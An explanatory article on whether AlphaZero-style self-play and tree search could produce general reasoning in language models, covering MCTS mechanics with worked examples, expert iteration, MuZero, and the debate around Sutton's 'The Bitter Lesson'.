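# AlphaZero-style self-play and search as a route to general reasoning in language models

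## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers hold that the method that made the program AlphaZero superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) can also produce general reasoning in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this method, the program plays against itself, searches ahead for better moves than it would otherwise play, trains on what the search found, and then repeats the process. These researchers believe that the same loop will keep improving a language model's reasoning for as long as developers can supply more computing power.

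DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games to study, so the program began by playing at random. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

A language model that learned to reason in the same way might generate a puzzle such as finding a whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7. It writes several attempts, most of them wrong, and a short program confirms that one answer, 23, is correct. Training then makes the working that led to 23 more likely, and the model moves on to puzzles with four divisors, then five, each a little harder than those it could solve before. No person writes a solution at any stage. Proponents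 hope that doing this enough, on enough kinds of problem, would produce a system that reasons better than the people whose writing it started from, on a wide range of subjects.

### The terms

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, a computer draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

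p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Developers first set the parameters by pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of human writing and gradually adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The network learns some facts of physics and rules of French grammar this way, without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text. Post-training follows. Kahn (2026) explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that human evaluators often rate the model's outputs at this stage, sometimes with just a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

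Post-training of that kind is already a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes so that the actions that led to high reward become more frequent. The reward gives the system less information than pretraining does, because pretraining supplies the right next token at every position. A reward is only a score for what the system did, often after hundreds of steps, and doesn't show which of those steps deserved the credit.

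A policy is a function that gives the probability of each possible next action. In AlphaZero, the actions are legal moves. A language model is already a policy, because it outputs a probability for each possible next token.

A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position or partial answer. AlphaZero's value function estimates the average result of games that continue from a position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). For a half-written solution, the natural counterpart is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. Such an estimate would be very useful in long chains of reasoning. If a solution has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently, the whole solution is right only about 36 percent of the time. An accurate value function would drop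 at the faulty step, and a search could turn back there instead of finishing the solution.

A verifier is whatever checks whether an answer is right. In Go, the verifier is the rules, which determine who won, and in the remainder puzzle it is three divisions. For other tasks it may be a program that checks formal proofs, a set of tests for computer code, or a second trained model that grades essays, though its grades are much less reliable than a proof check. A verifiable domain is a kind of task with a verifier that is reliable and takes little compute to run.

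A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. For the puzzle, the model might list the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5 (3, 8, 13, 18, 23) and test each against the other two conditions. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a model can add tokens to its own context and so, in principle, carry out any algorithm before it gives a result.

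Research on games and research on language were separate for most of this history. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one, which Fast Company Middle East (2026) described as a landmark for the entire field. Computers took far longer to beat champions at Go than at chess because a Go player chooses among about 250 moves a turn, against about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned without the human games that AlphaGo had studied. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, without losing one. Late in 2024 OpenAI released the first of the reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents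 that learn by doing* traces both these models and AlphaGo to reinforcement learning.

### Six premises

The step from Go to general reasoning depends on six premises, and good evidence for one of them can leave another untouched.

1. Improvement: search beats the policy that guides it, and training on what the search found makes the gain permanent. Even the crudest search illustrates the idea. Take a model that solves a certain kind of puzzle in one attempt out of ten, and allow it eight attempts and a checker. At least one attempt succeeds 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). If training on the successes then lifts the model to two in ten, the same eight attempts succeed 83 percent of the time, and the next round starts from there. AlphaZero's search is far more selective than repeated guessing but plays the same part in the loop. The arithmetic also exposes a precondition, which researchers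 call coverage: the starting model must produce a correct answer at least occasionally. A model whose chance is zero gains nothing from eight attempts or from eight million.

2. Representation: researchers can cast reasoning in language as states, actions and outcomes. On paper this is easy. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, took the state to be the prompt plus whatever text the model has written so far, the action to be the next token, and the reward to be an evaluation of the text. Size is one difficulty, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length, and they responded by letting a single action cover a longer run of tokens. A second difficulty concerns what the state leaves out. A Go board, together with the record of earlier moves, contains everything that bears on the result,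 while the text of a question about medicine or politics contains only a small part of what bears on its answer. Silver and Sutton concede as much when they write that the power to run any algorithm concerns only a model's internal computation and does not connect it to the external world.

3. Curriculum: self-play supplies an endless stream of suitably hard problems. Go provides this at no extra cost because it is a two-player zero-sum game, one in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. AlphaZero's opponent was always the latest version of its own network, so the opposition grew stronger at the same rate as the player. Silver and Sutton consider growth of this kind indispensable, on the ground that a learner which keeps improving will soon outstrip any fixed procedure for generating data. A question in physics has no opponent, though, and a language model has to find its hard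 problems some other way, perhaps by inventing them. Tian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it remained unclear how to construct a counterpart to AlphaGo's self-play data for language.

4. Signal: a reliable enough verifier exists. The rules of Go never misjudge a finished game. Feedback on ordinary writing is, as Tian and colleagues note, often subjective and without any straightforward measure of success. Human raters can fill the gap only up to a point, and Kahn gives the standard illustration. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to every expert who was commenting, and it later proved a key to the win. Had those experts been handing out the rewards, they might well have trained the move away. Silver and Sutton draw the general conclusion that reliance on human judgement puts a ceiling on performance, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its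 rater undervalues. The words "reliable enough" carry a lot in this premise. Training pushes a model towards whatever its verifier accepts, including the wrong answers that it accepts.

5. Transfer: skill that a model gains where a machine can check its answers carries over to tasks where no machine can. AlphaZero offers no precedent here. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, adds that a chess network cannot play Go well. What proved general was the algorithm, which had to start again from random play every time. Language models give supporters better grounds for hope, because a single network handles every task, and any training that changes how it works through algebra may also change how it works through a contract. Whether the change is an improvement is a question for experiment.

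6. Scale: gains continue as computing power grows. Developers can spend more on a larger network, on more training experience, or on more computation for each question (test-time compute). Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's scalability along all three as "impressive and potentially unlimited", and Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" generalises from cases of this sort to the whole history of AI. Neither settles how steep the curve is for language. If every further gain costs ten times as much as the one before, the gains continue in theory and budgets end them in practice.

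Signal and Transfer can partly substitute for each other. Silver and Sutton expect usable signals almost everywhere once AI systems act in the world, and their examples include exam results, error rates, sales figures and a user's resting heart rate. If they are right, a model could train directly on a great many tasks, and the claim would depend less on whether skill carries over from mathematics. If trustworthy signals instead exist only in games, formal proof and computer code, the claim that the reasoning is general depends almost entirely on Transfer. If Transfer fails while the other five premises hold, the recipe would still produce extraordinarily strong systems in verifiable domains, which would be a large result but would not amount to general reasoning.

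### The strong claim and the moderate claim

The stronger of the two versions of the claim in circulation is that self-play and search need no human data. Silver is its best-known proponent. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, which Kahn quotes, he called language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and said that going further "will require our AIs to actually figure things out for themselves". He has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Since language models are made by pretraining on human text, this version is, strictly speaking, a claim that general reasoning can be reached without them.

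Silver and Sutton's paper makes a weaker claim than the investor's summary does. They predict that experience will eventually dwarf human data in scale, which leaves room for some human data at the start. The example they rely on, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more, so it is evidence for a method that starts with human data.

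The moderate claim explicitly starts with a pretrained model and adds self-play and search. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, supports it. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he said he was sure that large foundation models (big pretrained networks, including language models) would be "the key component" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability. In the same conversation, which CMSWire also published, he supported hybrid systems that combine neural networks with methods such as AlphaGo's tree search. According to daily.dev's summary, *AlphaGo at 10*, his post for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match names Gemini (Google's family of models), AlphaGo's search and planning methods, and specialised tools as the ingredients of a road map to AGI. He does not claim that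 these are sufficient. When Kantrowitz pressed him, he leaned towards thinking that one or two more big breakthroughs were necessary, and he listed better long-term reasoning and planning among the things still missing.

The moderate and strong claims differ most in coverage. Two players who place stones at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaZero had something to learn from in its first hour. Random tokens almost never form a solved puzzle, let alone a sound argument. The moderate claim avoids this problem because a model that has read human text starts with some chance of success on a huge range of problems. A defender of the strong claim has to explain how a system without human data would earn its first rewards in anything resembling general reasoning. Silver argues for attempting it anyway because a model trained on human text also picks up its writers'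 mistaken ideas. He and Sutton observe that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and that people moved past such ideas only by testing them against the world through experiment.

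## How AlphaZero improves itself by search

AlphaZero plays against itself, searches at each position, and trains its neural network so that the network's first guess at a position moves closer to what the search found there.

### One cycle, step by step

AlphaZero has one neural network, written f_θ, where θ stands for all of its parameters. For a board position s, the network computes two outputs at once:

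(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The output p is the policy, which gives a probability p_a for each legal move a. The output v is the value of the position, from −1 to +1, for the player whose turn it is. At the start of training, θ is random, so neither output is informative.

The search uses these outputs to build a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. Exploring such a tree and spending more effort on its promising branches is called tree search, and AlphaZero uses a kind called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It works in rounds called simulations, each of which normally adds one position to the tree, and AlphaZero ran 800 of them for every move it played in training. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

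- P(s,a), the prior: the probability that the network gave the move when s entered the tree
- N(s,a), the visit count: how many simulations have gone through the move so far
- Q(s,a), the mean value that those simulations returned

Every simulation starts at the root and works its way down. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence bound for trees":

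score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to moves from s, and k is the exploration constant, which the developers choose. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. A move's bonus shrinks with each visit to that move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

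If a position has three legal moves and 25 visits so far, and k is 1.5, then k × √N(s) is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. The bonus for move A is 7.5 × 0.6 / 16, or about 0.28.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simulation goes to B, even though the network gave A twice the probability, because A has already had 15 visits with mediocre results. In practice k grows slightly with the number of visits. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it as 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

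The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In a step called expansion, the program adds that position and runs the network on it once to get the priors for its moves and an estimate v of how good it is. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol also played quick games to the end from new positions to help judge them, but its successors use only the network.

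The next step is backup, in which the program carries v up the path to the root. It adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and updates each mean, reversing the sign of v at alternate levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Suppose the simulation through B returns −0.6. B's mean falls from 0.3 to (8 × 0.3 − 0.6) / 9 = 0.2 and its score to about 0.43, still above A's 0.39. If the next simulation also returns −0.6, B's score drops to about 0.33 and the search switches to A.

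For at least four decades before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search instead of this kind of averaging. Alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single evaluation up to the root. Silver and colleagues argued in the first AlphaZero paper that this also passes up the biggest errors in a neural network's evaluations, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel errors out.

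Once the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a new policy, π:

π_a = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ sets how sharply the policy concentrates on the most visited move. Suppose B keeps looking better as the tree deepens, and after 100 simulations the visit counts for A, B and C are 20, 70 and 10. With τ = 1, the new policy is their shares of the visits, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, it sharpens to about 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02. Visit counts are a steadier target than mean values because a move can have a high mean after two lucky visits, but it reaches 70 visits only if its mean stays high.

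During training AlphaZero picks its move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search may try even a move the network has all but ruled out. In a match it plays the most visited move. When a training game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game as a triple (s, π, z), with z taken from the side of the player to move, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

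l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the value the network predicted and the result of the game. In the second, π·log p means the sum of π_a × log p_a over all moves. With its minus sign, this term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the example, p was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and π is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the term is about 1.18 and would fall to 0.80 if p matched π. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B. The third term is regularisation, a small constant c (unrelated to k) times the sum of the squares of all the parameters. It discourages extreme parameter values that fit the latest games too closely.

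### Why search improves the policy

A policy's expected result at a position is the average of the values of its moves, weighted by how often it plays them. Moving weight to better moves raises that average. If the mean values in the example are right, the network's own policy has an expected result of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.15, and the search's policy has one of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.23. A standard theorem of reinforcement learning extends this to whole games. If a new policy's average, calculated from the old policy's true move values, is at least as high as the old policy's at every position, then playing the new policy for the whole game is at least as good from every position.

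MCTS applies the same step at every position in the tree, shifting visits towards the moves that return better values. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) treats a modern variant of MCTS as repeated improvement inside the tree that produces a better policy at the root. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows more precisely that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for deviating from the network's priors. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate.

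Search improves only the current move, but training the network on the search results makes the gain last. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed this loop of search and training independently of DeepMind and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches from each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next expert. The gain from each round is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice that guides it, and by how much of the expert's play the new apprentice learns.

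They tested the two parts of the loop separately on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate an unguided tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search, which won 97 percent of games against the unguided version. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56 percent against the original. Later in training, apprentices comfortably outplayed experts from earlier rounds, so the network could reach a level of play without search that had previously required it.

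The finished program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran 100,000. Anthony and colleagues acknowledged that a later MoHex was about 250 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means roughly a 75 percent chance of winning. They also used only a small 9 × 9 board.

### When search fails to improve the policy

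The improvement theorem assumes correct values, but a real search has only estimates and a limited number of simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MCTS variants are often mainly heuristics and rarely have a provable improvement.

Too few simulations can make the policy worse even when the values are right. If the search in the example stopped after one visit, to move A, which had the highest prior, the target would be A with probability 1. That policy has a value of 0.1, lower than the 0.15 of the network's original policy.

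Gumbel AlphaZero, a later version of the algorithm, is meant for this situation. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes how it samples a few candidate moves according to the network's probabilities, then runs its simulations in rounds that eliminate the weaker candidates until one is left. It also builds the training target from estimated values instead of visit counts. According to *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on designing quantum circuits, Gumbel AlphaZero guarantees an improvement only if the value estimates at the root are accurate.

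Poor value estimates do more damage than small budgets because a bigger search doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose B's true value is −0.3, because the opponent has a strong reply that the network scores as weak. The original policy is then worth −0.03 and the search's policy −0.19, so training would teach the network the worse policy. Averaging over more positions doesn't help if the network misestimates most of the positions that follow B in the same way. The search has to reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

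If the search doesn't get that far, game results correct the error over time. Players who choose B keep losing, so z = −1 repeatedly enters the training loss and the value of the positions after B falls. This works only because z is correct, since a judge that made the same mistake as the network would confirm it.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, using 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) per move. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match. A second run with a larger network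 lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind played the resulting program against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training procedure. AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate self-play games only after it won more than 55 percent of its games against the previous best, and used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero updates one network continuously and doesn't use symmetry, which chess and shogi lack. The first AlphaZero paper reported a 100-game match with Stockfish. In December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, replaced that match with a much larger one and added new matches against the shogi champion Elmo and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

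| Program | Opponent | Result | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses | 2 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses | 2 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 3 hours plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 91.2% of games won | 3 hours plus 15 seconds a move |
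| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 61% of games won | 3 hours plus 15 seconds a move |

All the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero players in these matches ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. Stockfish and Elmo ran on 44 conventional processor cores, the hardware they were built for, so the two sides in the chess and shogi matches did not have equal computing power. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero lost six chess games but scored only about 57 percent of the points, counting each draw as half a point. In Go, it played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days.

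The best evidence that search improves the policy comes from a separate tournament with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues entered the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days twice, once with search and once without, when it simply played the network's highest-probability move. Without search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. With search, the same network was rated 5,185. A gap of over 2,000 points means the version without search would almost never beat the version with it.

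"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also tested the value of human data by training a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network began well ahead of the self-taught one and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The win over AlphaGo Master is harder to interpret, because Master used handcrafted features as well as human games.

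DeepMind spent most of AlphaZero's training compute on playing games, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate them and only 16 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The first AlphaZero paper had reported 34 hours of training for Go and superhuman play within 24 hours. In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero needed 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee.

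### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game inside its search to determine which moves were legal, what position followed each move, and when the game had ended. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaced these rules with a learned model.

The model has three parts. The first converts the board (or the recent frames of a video game) into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state and any reward the move earns. The third computes a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search runs as before, but through hidden states. Training follows the real game for five moves at a time and adjusts all three parts together, so that the predicted policies, values and rewards match the search's policies,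 the eventual results and the actual rewards. A hidden state doesn't have to record where the pieces stand, as long as it supports good predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. It also set a record on a standard test of 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero could not have attempted without a simulator. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best method on 42 of the games.

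To test whether another learning method could do as well without search, the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, and removed the search. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Even a very small search can be enough for learning, though it isn't guaranteed to improve the policy. MuZero learned an effective policy for Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight possible actions, although larger searches did much better.

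Extra search helped MuZero, which plans with a learned model, more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the trained system kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds of search per move, though it had trained on searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains were slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers attributed this to a less accurate model, which suggests that more search may not help when the model is flawed.

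MuZero still learned by playing the real game, which supplied correct results and the list of legal moves for its current position. Its model also assumed that each move has only one possible consequence, and the method didn't directly handle games with hidden cards, such as poker.

### The conditions the method enjoyed

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) claimed in *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the program could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning one in which both players see everything that affects the result. They also wrote that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified versions of tasks they have mastered, and presented AlphaZero as a step towards overcoming this. Board games gave the method five advantages, and anyone applying it to a task that lacks one of them has to find a substitute.

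This kind of search has worked where the rules were exact, or at least learnable. A search can look 20 moves ahead in chess because each imagined position is the one that would really arise from those moves. In Atari, MuZero searched with a learned model instead of exact rules, and extra search helped it less.

A player never had more than a few hundred legal moves. With 800 simulations, the search could visit every plausible move many times. The same number of simulations spread over tens of thousands of options would leave most of them unvisited. Later variants handle larger action spaces by searching only a sample of the possible actions, which helps only if the sample contains a good one.

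AlphaZero's value function was badly wrong early in training, but every game ended in a certain result, and training on those results kept correcting it without human help.

AlphaZero could start over almost effortlessly. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, more than 1,300 a second, and within each search it returned to the same position hundreds of times to try something else. A program can't do that with a surgical operation or a negotiation unless it has a simulator accurate enough to replace the real thing.

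AlphaZero played against itself in games where one side's win is the other's loss, so the games grew harder as it improved. In Go this process went smoothly, and the program did not forget how to beat its earlier versions. MuZero learned 57 Atari games without an opponent, but the games' designers had already supplied the challenges and the scoring.

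## What the bitter lesson says about search, learning and human data

AlphaZero's success in board games is a weak reason to expect the same method to work on language, because few tasks offer the conditions that helped it. Those who do expect this find a broader reason in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay on the history of AI. In his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it perhaps the most influential essay in AI history and noted that people have used it to justify scaling up language models.

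### The argument and its four cases

Sutton's conclusion is that general methods which exploit computing power end up far more effective than methods which depend on what researchers know about a task. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper. Its cost per unit falls exponentially, which Sutton treats as a generalisation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip).
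2. Researchers work as if it did not. Over a single project their computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to get a better result.
3. Such knowledge helps in the short run, then the gains level off, and it can even obstruct further progress. It complicates programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use, and researchers become committed to it.
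4. Search and learning go on improving. In Sutton's judgement they are the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation.

Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building their own understanding of space, objects or symmetry into machines, and should build in only "meta-methods" that can find such structure.

Relying on expert rules instead of learning is a tempting mistake because the rules can work better for years. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program full of expert rules scores 60 on a test and gains 2 points with every doubling of computing power, while a plain learning program scores 20 and gains 10. The two tie at 70 after five doublings, and the learning program leads from then on. If computing power doubles every two years, the expert program stays ahead for a decade, which is longer than most research projects last.

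Sutton supports the argument with four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using deep search. Researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game were dismayed and objected that people did not play by brute force. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by exploiting special features of the game, but search worked better once it ran at scale with a value function learned by self-play.

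In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states and that needed far more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation, along with huge training sets. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or cylinder-like shapes, or used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Deep neural networks replaced them all.

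Of the examples in "The Bitter Lesson", only chess and Go involve search. The winning systems in speech and vision learned from recordings and images that people had supplied, without search or self-play. The essay's evidence for AlphaZero's combination of search and self-play therefore comes entirely from games.

### What kind of inference this is

Sutton generalises from past cases, which he calls "historical observations", so how well his conclusion applies to a new field depends on how he picked the cases and how closely the field resembles them. He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which gives some reason to expect the pattern to continue as long as the price keeps falling. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after AI reaches human level, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one seventy-year period, which need not apply to the next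 seventy.

The conclusion also compares only two uses of a researcher's time and doesn't establish how far the better one will get. For example, search and learning could outperform hand-written rules in legal reasoning but remain well below a competent lawyer. Someone can therefore accept everything in the essay and still doubt that AlphaZero's method leads to general reasoning. Of the six premises, the essay supports Scale directly and Improvement to some extent.

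The bitter lesson helps very little with Signal, because researchers in all four fields could measure success, such as whether a program won the game or transcribed the word correctly. Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) was among the first replies to Sutton. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed that largely took her side, included the objection that the measure matched the goal in vision and speech, while a goal as vague as "solving intelligence" has no such measure. More computation lets a system score higher on whatever its developers measure, so the usefulness of a higher score depends on how well the measure matches the goal.

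### Are language models the lesson's best case or its next victim?

Language models fit the essay in two incompatible ways. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, every neural network is now an example of the lesson, and scale was the main reason for each advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6. This view is easy to defend. Developers trained these systems on one simple objective, predicting the next token, instead of writing in rules of grammar or logic. The results improved as the networks and training sets grew.

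The opposing view is that text is human knowledge, since each sentence in the training data records something a person had already worked out, and that the supply is finite. If so, pretraining resembles the chess principles of the 1980s in that it brings quick and satisfying gains, later levels off, and finally loses to systems that learn without it.

Sutton's essay contains support both for and against training language models on human text. He criticises researchers for building knowledge such as phonemes or edges into their programs, but he counts learning from huge training sets among the winning methods, even though the speech recordings came from people. By that standard, language models continue the approach that succeeded in speech recognition. But he ends by asking for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model of human writing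 mostly contains what people have discovered.

The disagreement matters more for some goals than for others. A speech recogniser only needs to transcribe as well as a careful listener, so learning from human examples doesn't hold it back. The same kind of data could limit a system meant to reason better than the people whose writing it learned from, depending on what developers add after pretraining.

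### Sutton and Patel on where to start

In the interview, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation and also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He called it a "sociological or industry question" whether they will run out of data and lose to systems that get more of it from experience. He expects they will, which would make them another instance of the bitter lesson. As of 2025, no such system had overtaken them.

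Sutton's main objection to language models concerns what pretraining teaches them and has little to do with scale. Pretraining teaches a model what a person would say in a given situation, and Sutton thinks this differs from learning what will happen. Patel replied that a model does learn what will happen when it predicts the next token and corrects the error. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and what matters is how the world responds to it. He added that a deployed model makes no lasting adjustment when a user's reply is unexpected.

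From this he argues that pretraining can't even supply a useful starting point. A statistical prior is an initial belief that may turn out to be true or false. Text prediction provides no goal, and so no standard for judging replies right or wrong. Without that standard, he says, the model's habits are not beliefs about anything.

Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model trained on human text gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. This is the best argument for the moderate claim. Patel pointed out that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and asked why the same approach couldn't extend to other fields.

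He also appealed to human learning, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter must make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so the young copy their elders and then make small changes. Sutton agreed with that description but regarded imitation as a thin layer over trial-and-error learning, which people share with other animals. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

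Sutton's statements about the starting point are more compatible with Patel's position than his tone suggests. He said that people can supply prior knowledge to a reinforcement learner because the reward provides a way to check it. He also accepted that a system solving mathematical problems can have a goal, finding the proof, and he compared mathematics to standard planning. Once a developer adds a verifier, then, the reward can test the habits that a model acquired in pretraining. The complaint that there is no right answer applies to a model with pretraining alone, so it does not refute the moderate claim, at least in mathematics.

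The remaining argument is historical. Sutton concedes that starting with human knowledge and then scaling up didn't have to be a mistake, but says that in practice it has "always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, an explanation he admitted was speculation. Neither Go nor AlphaProof settles whether he is right. The moderate claim proposes starting with human data and then learning from self-play, but the network that AlphaGo Zero overtook had only imitated human players. AlphaProof had no rival that began without human proofs.

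Lock-in is also a prediction more about researchers than about neural networks. Patel observed that many defenders of language models already expect most future computation to go into learning from experience. If they act on that expectation, they will avoid the error Sutton describes, even if their systems first learned from text.

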